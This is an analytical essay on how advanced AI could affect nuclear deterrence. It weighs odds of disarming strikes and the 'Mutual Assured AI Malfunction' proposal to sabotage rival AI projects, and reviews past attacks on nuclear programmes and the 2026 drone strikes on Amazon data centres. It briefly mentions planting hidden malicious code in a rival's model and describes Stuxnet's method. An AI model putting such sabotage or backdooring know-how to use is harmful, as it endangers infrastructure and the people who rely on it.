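| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of intercepting each missile | Average number that get through | Chance that none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | No defence | 5 | 0.6% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99% | No defence | 1 | 37% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 | 90% |

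Even in the last row, the attacker has a one-in-ten chance of being hit by at least one nuclear weapon. Submarines make the odds worse, because each can carry up to 200 warheads. If one submarine escaped and fired 100, a defence that stopped 90% would still let ten through.

Small arsenals are easier to eliminate. With ten launchers instead of 100 and no missile defence, the chance of destroying all of them is about 60% at a 95% success rate per launcher and about 90% at 99%. AI might therefore endanger North Korea's deterrent long before Russia's. Britain would also have reason to worry, since its retaliation may depend on one submarine at sea.

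The calculation assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', which is unlikely. Suppose the attacker's AI normally gives it a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, but there is a 4% chance that the defender has a new kind of netting that hides all of them. On average, the attacker still destroys about 95 out of 100. But its chance of destroying them all is about 35%, compared with 0.6% if their survival were independent, and there is a 4% chance that all 100 survive.

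A weakness shared across the defender's forces could help the attacker even more. If every launcher used the same faulty radio, an attacker that could detect its signal might find them all. The defender can reduce this danger by keeping missiles in silos, on trucks and on submarines, so that no single discovery exposes all of them.

Governments also disagree about how many surviving weapons would be too many. Academic theorists of deterrence mostly think that destroying 90% of an enemy's weapons is useless if the remaining 10% can still devastate the attacker. But the US government has long planned for what strategists call damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. An AI system that could not fully disarm Russia might still matter to a government that thinks this way, especially once war seemed unavoidable.

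### Fearon's reply

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon rejects the idea of either a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence. He first warns that if writers may give AGI any power that physics allows, they can always imagine a threat that defeats every defence. For example, a country could protect its launch systems from hacking by disconnecting them from outside networks, but someone could reply that AGI will brainwash the officers in charge. Fearon's only answer is that he doubts nuclear weapons would then be among our five biggest problems.

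A disarming strike depends on thousands of steps in which sensors, missiles, software and people must all work on the same day. Fearon cannot see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success when nobody can rehearse the operation. An attacker would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a miss to show with 95% confidence that its system missed fewer than one launcher in 1,000.

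Fearon's point about testing applies less to the search for launchers than to the attack itself. Every day, an attacker could predict where a launcher would be and check the prediction against later intelligence, without the defender noticing. But the attacker could not learn this way how the defender would behave in a crisis or under attack.

Fearon's other main argument is that a defender has many possible countermeasures, even without its own AGI. A general who chooses a route by tossing a coin in private is hard for any machine to predict. The defender can multiply decoys, or hide its submarines in a large lake such as Baikal, where enemy ships cannot follow. It could also avoid missile defences by smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities. Ukraine used smuggling in a conventional attack in June 2025, when it struck Russian airfields with drones it had hidden deep inside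 the country.

Russia already has similar ideas. It is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of kilometres. CNAS (2022) reports that Russia's Avangard, a manoeuvrable glider that carries a warhead at very high speed, has been in service since 2019. According to Fearon, Russia developed weapons such as Poseidon partly because the United States had withdrawn from the treaty limiting missile defences.

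Winter-Levy and Lalwani largely agree with Fearon about the technical obstacles. They differ from one of his sources, the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that some problems in combining sensor data may be impossible for any computer to solve. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. He and Lalwani also think arguments like Fearon's could fail for a while if AI improved faster than defenders could adapt, since governments can be slow to notice a danger even when the remedy is simple.

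### The case against Fearon

Pimpale's argument is the strongest reply to Fearon because it requires no new physics. He thinks a disarming strike has been impossible mainly because the satellites, drones and interceptors cost too much. If an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile $1 million, the country under attack can always afford more missiles than the attacker can afford interceptors. But if AI did most of the design and management, a leading state could build these systems cheaply while its rival's missiles still cost as much as before.

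He expects AI to make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and produce by the mid-2030s. But his example assumes a hundredfold cut in the price of an interceptor, to $100,000. After a tenfold cut, an interceptor would still cost as much as the missile, and the defender could add decoys for much less.

Even the tenfold cut looks optimistic. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, where research and development takes 28–48% of spending and administration about 21–22%. If AI eliminated both expenses, 31–51% of the spending would remain, so costs would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold cut would also require production costs to fall to between a fifth and a third of today's level. Pimpale points out that some expensive components contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts, so further savings are possible. But an order for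 100,000 interceptors would already spread the design costs over so many units that cheaper design would save little on each one.

Pimpale also estimates that the attacker would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI, but he puts the current American lead at about seven months. Unless that lead grew a great deal, a rival would have similar AI before the attacker finished its satellites. The rival would also see the launches and could respond in the meantime with decoys and more submarines.

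An advance in software alone would give the defender much less warning. Winter-Levy notes that a state could use better AI to analyse data it already collects, and its rivals might not find out. The most dangerous scenario seems to be such an advance combined with a surprise attack in peacetime. The attacker would still have to use its existing sensors to find every submarine on patrol.

*The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability* argues that deterrence is already weakening without superintelligence, because accurate conventional missiles and better surveillance threaten silos and launchers. Accuracy could also make a nuclear strike more tempting by allowing much smaller warheads, which Pimpale thinks could reduce the deaths from millions to tens of thousands. That would weaken the moral restraint on attacking, though it would not reduce a leader's fear of retaliation.

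Fearon's conclusion seems right for Russia and China in the near future. It is less certain for a country with only a few launchers, or if one state keeps a lead of several years. Fearon also accepts that AI could weaken today's nuclear forces and that restoring them would be expensive and risky.

### Why a false belief could still lead to war

Karl Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on how close anyone is to building it. He therefore warns that fear of a disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack, even if no such strike is possible.

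Fearon relies on the lack of testing to restrain the attacker, but it does little to reassure the defender. In the example with the netting, the attacker had a 35% chance of destroying every launcher. A cautious leader would never risk nuclear war on those odds, but the defender would face a 35% chance of losing all its launchers if the attacker's leader turned out to be reckless. The defender would also have to guess the odds from outside, so it might believe the chance was 35% when it was really close to zero.

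The defender could make the situation more dangerous without starting a war. It could build more warheads, keep its launchers on the road or allow junior officers to fire missiles if they lose contact with the capital. It could also plan to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack, a policy called launch on warning. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, but a state that feared losing its arsenal within ten minutes would leave less time for such a judgement.

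Horowitz (2026) argues that the less states trust their ability to retaliate, the more likely they are to use AI in their own nuclear forces in ways that raise the risk of escalation at machine speed. AI could also mislead the attacker's leaders. Lalwani doubts that a president would believe an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. But the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine over their own judgement, even though AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong.

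Fearon thinks a planned surprise attack is unlikely. He worries more about a crisis in which each side wants to strike first because it fears the other is about to attack. A modest improvement in AI could increase that fear without giving either side a realistic chance of disarming the other.

Mueller advises a country that leads in AI not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its military. He admits that the US government has limited influence over such claims, because companies seeking investment have strong reasons to exaggerate. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, also sees "a great deal of hype" about military AI and uses Hendrycks and colleagues as her example. Their warning about superweapons could add to a rival's fear. A government that took the warning seriously but did not want a war might try to sabotage the other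 side's AI project before it produced such a weapon.

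## The proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that warned of AI superweapons, centres on sabotage. It predicts that states will damage any rival AI project that seems about to give its owner dominance, and argues that fear of such attacks could keep the peace. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI and later joined Meta.

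The idea of attacking data centres predates MAIM. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international halt to frontier AI that participating states should be willing to enforce with air strikes. MAIM in its simplest form, by contrast, needs no treaty, because each state would decide for itself when to act.

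### The argument step by step

The argument is that a project to build superintelligence endangers other states whether or not the AI stays under control. A state that controls a superintelligence could use it to dominate every other state. If the state loses control, the AI itself could threaten everyone, including the state's allies. Other states therefore have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

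States also have the means to sabotage a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that frontier AI requires data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that, since every government knows this, none will dare to bid openly for dominance.

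The argument tends to obscure that the two dangers call for different kinds of sabotage. If China feared only American dominance, it could protect itself by stealing the American model, because the danger would come from the gap between the two countries. If it feared that the AI would escape human control, stealing a copy would make things worse, and China would have to hold back its own project too.

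In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney makes the argument easier to test by assuming that the United States is the leader and China the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China's attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that all three happen.

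Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But his second step already includes a delay of that length, so his figures put the chance of the delay at 42%, and 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also gives in. Neither figure covers the best outcome for deterrence, in which the United States holds back before China attacks. For mild sabotage, one of his readers put the three chances at 90%, 95% and 70%, or about 60% overall, but saw only about a 20% chance that China would go as far as direct strikes.

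### The prediction and the advice

MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. The prediction is that rivals will sabotage a bid for superintelligence whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. Hendrycks and colleagues call this the default. The recommendation is that governments should accept this situation and make it less dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the original paper blurs the two.

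In April 2025 Abecassis asked why, if MAIM is the default, nobody was yet going beyond export controls to threaten or sabotage AI projects. The simplest answer is that no project seemed close enough to superintelligence to justify the risk. That answer became less convincing in November 2026, when Anthropic told investors that its research had passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

Most of the advice aims to prevent sabotage from turning into war. States would agree on an escalation ladder that runs from covert interference in training, through open cyberattacks and physical strikes, to wider hostilities. A government that objected to a project would start at the bottom to give its rival a chance to stop. Developers would build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. Rivals would also let each other see enough to distinguish a dangerous project from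 a service for ordinary customers, at first through spying and later through inspections.

The most unusual advice is to leave AI projects vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that each could still destroy the other. The United States left that treaty in 2002, which suggests that such restraint does not last long once one side believes it can defend itself.

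Keeping laboratories vulnerable also conflicts with the same paper's proposals for nonproliferation, which, according to Hatz (2025) in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, include protecting model weights. The two aims are compatible only if a laboratory can keep out terrorists and criminals but not the Chinese or American intelligence services, which is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. Delaney therefore suggests that people who favour MAIM should not want laboratories to reach SL5. A company would find it awkward to tell its customers or shareholders that it had stayed vulnerable to foreign spies to help keep the peace.

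Someone could accept the prediction and still reject the advice. Delaney compares three outcomes: MAIM leads to nuclear war, MAIM leads to a negotiated slowdown, or the United States builds superintelligence unopposed. Someone who thinks humanity has almost no chance of controlling superintelligence without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one. Someone who mainly fears nuclear war, or who would hate to share the future with the Chinese Communist Party, might prefer the United States to race.

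### When a rival would attack

A rival gains from an attack if

*q* · *D* > *c* + *R*

where *q* is the chance that the attack delays the project, *D* is the value of the delay to the attacker, *c* is the cost of carrying out the attack and *R* is the expected harm from retaliation. The earlier example of a raid on New's data centres used the same calculation.

The table uses invented numbers to compare a covert cyberattack with a missile strike. A value of 100 represents what China would lose if the United States gained lasting dominance.

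| | Covert cyberattack | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|
| *q*, chance of delaying the project | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| *D*, value of the delay | 50 | 50 |
| *q* · *D* | 30 | 35 |
| *c*, cost of the attack | 2 | 10 |
| *R*, expected retaliation | 8 | 60 |
| *c* + *R* | 10 | 70 |
| Does China gain by attacking? | Yes | No |

China's threat of a cyberattack is credible here because China would gain from carrying it out, but its threat of a missile strike is not. An *R* of 60 could mean a one-in-five chance of a war three times as bad as American dominance. Even if the missiles ended the danger of dominance for good, raising *D* to 100, China would only break even.

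The value of a delay depends on what the attacker can do with the time. The best Chinese models are about six and a half months behind the American ones, so a six-month delay would let China almost catch up. Russia has no comparable AI industry, so it would gain little except six months of safety. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state in that position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models.

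A credible threat may still fail to deter. Suppose a successful bid for superintelligence is worth 100 to the United States, and the bid costs 30 whether or not it succeeds. If China is certain to attack and has a 60% chance of stopping the project, the bid has a 40% chance of success. Its expected benefit is 40, which is more than its cost, so the United States tries anyway and China attacks. If the bid cost 55, the same threat would deter the United States.

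Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised this problem in 2025. A state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed by a rival, so it may as well continue and risk sabotage. Abecassis has seen something similar in tabletop exercises, where players representing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's projects. The sabotage slowed both projects, but he never saw it stop one. He says the sample is small.

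The attacker could add a threat against something other than AI, such as a port or the power grid. In the example, threatening another 15 of damage would be enough to deter a bid that cost 30. Abecassis notes that this would turn MAIM from deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment, with a much greater risk of escalation.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. The threat would force that state to spend money on protection instead of research, and might steer it away from the most dangerous methods. If it continued anyway, other states would know its intentions. These benefits are real, but considerably smaller than deterring every state, which is what the original paper promised.

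### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that the differences between the two cases are often as instructive as the similarities. For MAIM, the differences affect the proposal's central idea.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the state threatens | To destroy its attacker's cities and industry | To damage a rival's AI project |
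| When it would act | After a nuclear attack has begun | Before the project succeeds |
| How visible the trigger is | Satellites and radar detect missiles within minutes | Research advances gradually inside companies |
| How likely the threat is to work | Almost certain if enough weapons survive | Uncertain, because the project may recover |
| Whether it can repeat the threat | Yes, as long as nobody attacks | Yes, but each attack may work less well than the last |

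The most important difference between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is timing. A state with secure nuclear forces can wait, because it can still retaliate after an attack. A state that relies on sabotage has to act before a rival's AI project succeeds, and it can't know when that will be. Mazarr therefore argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of mutual assured destruction (MAD). The Cold War didn't become a direct war because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the official policy.

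MAIM is in one respect more credible than mutual assured destruction, because a leader who sabotages a rival's AI project gets something he wants. A leader whose country has just suffered a nuclear attack gains little by killing millions of people on the other side, and strategists spent decades trying to explain why he would do it. The incentive to sabotage would also make attacks more common under MAIM.

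The threat of cyberattack may also weaken with use, because defenders can learn from each attack, whereas a nuclear threat that works never has to reveal which weapon would have carried it out. Suppose each successful cyberattack delays the American project by six months, but the defenders learn enough from every attempt to halve the next one's chance of success. With the numbers in the table, an attack is worthwhile for China only if its chance of success is above 20%. China would attack at 60% and again at 30%, but not at 15%. The expected delay from both attacks is 5.4 months, slightly less than the current American lead.

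Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made MAD work, including a clear red line, clear attribution and a retaliatory force that survives a first strike, and they find that MAIM fails or may fail all of them. Hendrycks and Khoja object that MAIM works by pre-emption and so needs neither retaliation nor attribution, since a state that expects sabotage may hold back without knowing who would do it. They compare MAIM instead to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They also expect less from MAIM than MAD achieved, since it only has to prevent a bid for superintelligence for some years, until states can reach an agreement they can verify.

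That reply addresses most of the seven points, but it does not address the red line or the visibility of the trigger. A saboteur needs a clear red line and a visible trigger at least as much as a state planning to retaliate does.

### Whether a rival could see enough

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two mistakes a state could make. It might attack a harmless project that it mistook for a bid for dominance, or it might miss a real bid until it was too late. He thinks Hendrycks and colleagues rely too much on counting chips and data centres, because new algorithms, model designs and ways of using data also matter and spies can overlook them. American officials from two administrations said that DeepSeek's R1 had surprised them in January 2025, though the company was open about its interest in AI.

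Spying also creates problems. A spy who can tell how far a rival's research has advanced can usually also steal it, so the rival may not care whether the spy came to monitor the research or to steal it. A state that fears sabotage also has a reason to spread false reports that its research is going badly. If its rival found out, it would trust such reports even less.

If *p* is the probability that a suspicious project really is a bid for dominance, the expected gain from attacking it falls to *p* · *q* · *D*, while what the attacker stands to lose stays the same. With the numbers for a covert cyberattack, China should attack a project whenever *p* exceeds one in three, even if it is probably harmless. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr call the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

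*The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* overstates its objection that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. If China can see what the United States is doing, and a bid costs the United States 55, there is a peaceful equilibrium in which the United States makes no bid because China would attack it.

If China can see nothing, however, the only equilibrium is one in which each side varies its choice unpredictably. If the United States never made a bid, China would stop attacking, and the United States would then gain by making one. With these numbers, the United States makes a bid a third of the time and China attacks three quarters of the time, so in half of all cases China attacks a project that was no threat. Real governments would have some information, so their situation would fall somewhere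 between these cases.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a problem with any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least offers a remedy, because a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because the state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could avoid this by threatening something it can already see, such as a large data centre whose owner refuses to say what it is for, but it would then be threatening many ordinary businesses.

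Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the fear would exist without MAIM. The doctrine could still make mistakes more likely if, as they hope, norms shift until the world accepts sabotage as self-defence. If that shift reduced the expected retaliation for a cyberattack from 8 to 3, China would attack whenever the chance of a real bid was above one in six.

### Where the red line is

Nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because a missile is either launched or not. AI developers, by contrast, approach superintelligence in small steps, so a state could keep each step too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing.

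Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", which they define as fully autonomous AI research, unlike today's AI-assisted research. A large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human direction would clearly cross it. But a company could automate most of its research without crossing it. If the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose from about a quarter to 60%, then 90%, with a few people still signing off on experiments, the company could truthfully say it had not crossed the line.

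Abecassis adds that general improvements move a model towards the line even if nobody intends it. A model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research. Its abilities can also grow after training, when developers give it new tools, so an inspector's initial test might underestimate them.

Proponents reply that deterrence can work with a vague red line. Hendrycks and Khoja mention American generals who have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Delaney gives the example of Russian pilots, who fly more cautiously near NATO's borders than they would if they were sure nobody would shoot.

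Both examples involve acts that the other side would notice. A government knows when its power grid has failed or a foreign jet has entered its airspace, and only its response is uncertain. With AI research, there is doubt about whether anything has happened. Hendrycks and Khoja expect regular talks to narrow this doubt, and failing that, they say early attacks would show a rival that it had gone too far. An attack can do this only if the victim recognises it. If covert sabotage makes a training run fail and the engineers blame a faulty chip, they won't know they have been warned. If the saboteur makes sure they understand, it gives up the secrecy that kept *R* low.

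### Whether the project would survive

If a saboteur ruins a training run, the developer can usually restart from a copy saved earlier in the run. Abecassis expects most attacks to cause delay rather than failure. Physical destruction would take longer to repair, but Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that either the United States or China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A developer could also spread its training over many sites or build underground.

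Hendrycks and Khoja reply that all this takes time and money, and that a company that spent two years moving into a bunker would fall behind its competitors. This seems right for now for training the largest models. Sabotage might also work without destroying anything. Delaney suggests China could make the US military doubt an American model by planting hidden malicious code in it, or merely by claiming to have done so.

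The argument is weaker for the research agents. In the earlier example, Anthropic's agents could run on about 2,400 chips, few enough to fit in an ordinary building. Their experiments would need many more chips, but those could be harder to find if they were spread across several sites.

Hiding AI development will also get easier. One of Delaney's readers assumes that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI-assisted verification will help by the time development needs so few chips. Arnold objects that nobody has built these tools yet and that they might come too late.

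### Whether an attack would lead to war

A state considering an attack must also consider how its victim would respond. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile attack would be far more dangerous. According to Delaney, the United States does not seem able to recognise an attack with China's long-range missiles as non-nuclear. American officers would have perhaps half an hour after detecting the missiles to guess whether they carried nuclear warheads.

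Arnold fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack first. This danger seems smaller than it is with nuclear weapons. Bombing a data centre in Virginia would not stop American hackers or submarines from striking one in Inner Mongolia, so the side that attacked first would not protect its own project. It might still gain time, which in a race could be reason enough to attack first.

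Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the escalation ladder to prevent a small attack from becoming a war. Delaney's reader thinks it might work, since American leaders who wanted to retaliate could sabotage a Chinese project instead of bombing something. Delaney suggests that China could also make an attack easier to accept by slowing its own research at the same time. If China sabotaged American laboratories while expanding its own, American leaders would see the sabotage as an attempt to win the race.

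The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", whereas Hendrycks and Khoja apply that description to the bid for superintelligence, which they think a rival could treat as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to shift in their favor, as it did with MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. That may happen, but the view of the country under attack also matters, and it would probably see foreign missiles destroying the property of its largest companies.

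### If automated research moves too fast

Delaney points out that MAIM works best when AI improves at an intermediate speed. If AI improves slowly, followers keep up and nobody gains a lead worth attacking, while if it improves very fast, the attacker has no time to act. Abecassis thinks fully automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this at months to years, which they consider plenty of time to act.

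A few months may not be enough time for a government to work its way up an escalation ladder. Suppose superintelligence arrives six months after the full automation of AI research, and a rival needs two months to detect the automation and another month to agree on a response. That leaves three months. If each step takes two months to try and assess, the rival has time for only one. It would have to choose between a mild attack that might not be enough and a severe one without any warning, which is the choice the ladder was supposed to prevent.

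Abecassis would draw the red line much earlier, for example at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other states can observe both, and they would have years to respond. A major drawback is that the world would have to give up some of the chips' civilian benefits. An early threat is also harder to believe, because a government that might fight to stop a superintelligence six months away would probably not fight over a chip factory. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier red lines might become necessary, but they think states would first need the transparency that MAIM is meant to bring about.

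### What Chinese leaders would have to believe

Much of this debate is between Americans speculating about what China would do. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the strategic importance of AI as American ones. Delaney mostly agrees, but notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Another of Delaney's readers thinks the Politburo will find the idea outlandish until it sees clear evidence, and that Chinese technology executives will keep telling it that they are only a little behind.

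Mazarr reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. If that view led China to see only a 30% chance that an American lead would bring dominance, the value of the delay in the table would fall from 50 to 15. A covert cyberattack would then be worth 9, slightly less than its downside of 10, and the United States could race without much fear of sabotage.

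The Chinese government might become more worried after a serious incident or a visible American breakthrough. But there is little sign that it would accept the reasoning behind MAIM if China were the target. When American analysts discussed bombing Chinese data centres, Global Times called it terrorism and did not mention a stable balance.

### Protecting AI projects instead of leaving them vulnerable

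Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, is almost the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely and make sure that neither fell far behind. They would also protect their data centres and the rest of society against attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. In the example, a cyberattack would no longer be worthwhile if protection cut its chance of success from 60% to 15%.

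Mazarr can recommend this because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single advance would let one country dominate the other. If he is wrong, and automated research gives the leader a sudden and lasting advantage, its rivals would strongly prefer that it not be well protected. *AGI Governance through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* takes the opposite approach, extending MAIM to every participating state and to an international body that controls compute.

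Protection could also be dangerous while a state was still building it. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a rival's hardening of its data centres and refusal of inspections as evidence of hostile intentions. But a government that began moving its chips underground only because it feared sabotage would look the same from outside. If its rival believed an attack had a 60% chance of working this year and a 15% chance once the bunkers were finished, it would have a reason to attack early.

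## Attacks on nuclear programmes and on data centres

As far as anyone knows, no government has attacked a rival's AI project to keep it from reaching AGI. Governments have attacked nuclear programmes to keep rivals from getting nuclear weapons, and have sometimes considered such attacks but decided against them. In 2026 Iran hit commercial data centres, though not to slow anyone's AI research.

### Nuclear programmes from 1963 to 2026

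In 1963 the Kennedy administration considered ways to stop China from getting the bomb, including air strikes and sabotage. That July it sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who was not interested. A State Department study in 1964 argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack, which might delay the programme by only a few years. In September President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked strike.

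American intelligence on China's nuclear programme was poor. Analysts had found the test site at Lop Nur in satellite photographs, but they expected no test before the end of 1964, partly because they thought China lacked the plutonium. China tested a uranium bomb on 16 October. An attack on the suspected plutonium sites would probably have left that bomb intact. The United States turned out to be able to live with a nuclear-armed China, though the prospect had seemed to call for war. China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and Richard Nixon visited Beijing five years later.

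Israel had an easier target in 1981 because Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad, was no secret. France had sold it to Iraq openly, and international inspectors visited it. On 7 June eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it before Iraq had loaded its fuel. Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret. By a common estimate, its nuclear workforce grew from about 400 people to 7,000 over the following decade. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that the attack had turned a drifting effort into a determined one. Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. Both may be right, but the raid also made the programme much harder to find. When an American-led coalition attacked Iraq in January 1991, its target list included two nuclear sites. Inspectors later found more than 20 and did most of the work of dismantling the programme.

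The attack on Syria seems to have worked better. In 2007 Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside a building in the eastern desert, where Syria was building a reactor with North Korean help. The CIA was highly confident that it was a reactor but had low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because the agency couldn't find a plant for extracting the plutonium. The United States declined to bomb the reactor, and Israel bombed it on 6 September. Israel then kept quiet about the attack, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate. Syria cleared the site and is not known to have started again.

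Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, required more detailed knowledge of its target than any of these bombings. It attacked the centrifuges at Natanz, in Iran, which enrich uranium by spinning it very fast. The worm spread between ordinary computers until it found industrial controllers set up exactly like those at Natanz. It then sped up the motors from 1,064 turns a second to 1,410 for 15 minutes, waited almost a month and slowed them nearly to a stop, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. American officials estimated that the attack delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years, but some analysts doubt there was much delay, since Iran soon had more centrifuges than before. Iran also built up its own hacking forces.

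In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. They knew where the main sites were because Iran had declared them and inspectors had worked there for years. The United States dropped 14 of its heaviest conventional bombs on Natanz and the underground plant at Fordow, and Israel killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. An early American intelligence report put the delay to Iran's programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran stopped cooperating with inspectors, who could no longer verify where it kept about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

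Eight months later, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again, with much wider aims, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz nearly stopped. The strikes damaged entrances at the Natanz nuclear site and put a heavy-water plant out of operation. Reuters reported in May that American intelligence agencies thought Iran would need up to a year to build a bomb, the same as after the 2025 strikes and up from three to six months before them. So the much larger war seems to have added almost nothing to the delay, probably because the easier targets were already gone and the enriched uranium was still there.

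| Attack | Destroyed | Survived | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | The main reactor | The scientists | Disputed |
| Syria, 2007 | The only known reactor | Little that outsiders know of | No known restart |
| Iran, Stuxnet | About 1,000 centrifuges | About 8,000 centrifuges | Almost none to two years |
| Iran, 2025 | Most of the working enrichment capacity | About 440 kg of highly enriched uranium | A few months to two years |
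| Iran, 2026 | Entrances and some supporting plants | Probably the same uranium | Little or none beyond 2025 |

### When states attack, and whether it works

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, uses data on pairs of countries from 1941 to 2000 to study when states attack, or seriously consider attacking, another country's nuclear programme. A state was more likely to do either if it had fought the other country before, if that country was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests.

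All three apply to how the United States sees China, and the first and third also apply to how China sees the United States. But attacks are so rare that even a large increase in the risk can leave it small. The main targets since 1945 also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them.

Leaders' beliefs about AI should also affect the likelihood of an attack. According to a RAND paper quoted in the newsletter Import AI, preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the first state to develop it to keep those advantages. The newsletter concludes that a country is more likely to attack if it is in the lead. That doesn't follow from the quoted passage, since a country that is behind would have at least as much to fear.

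In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann asked whether attacks on nuclear programmes had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. They found that some had caused delays, mainly when the attacker could destroy something the programme depended on, but that such opportunities are uncommon. There have been too few attacks to draw conclusions with much statistical confidence. Attackers also choose targets they expect to destroy, so the record probably overstates how well attacks would work in general.

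### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the war began, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone struck near a third data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from putting out fires. An Iranian news agency linked the Bahrain attack to the role of such centres in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work.

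Amazon divides each cloud region into separate groups of data centres, called availability zones, so that if one fails the others can take over. The Emirati region has three zones, and its services could survive the loss of one, but the drones disabled two. Banks, payment companies and delivery apps had outages. Amazon urged its customers to move their work to other parts of the world. Some did so quickly, including the ride-hailing company Careem, which moved overnight and was running again. Moving was harder for companies that hadn't kept copies of their data elsewhere or were required by law to keep it in the country.

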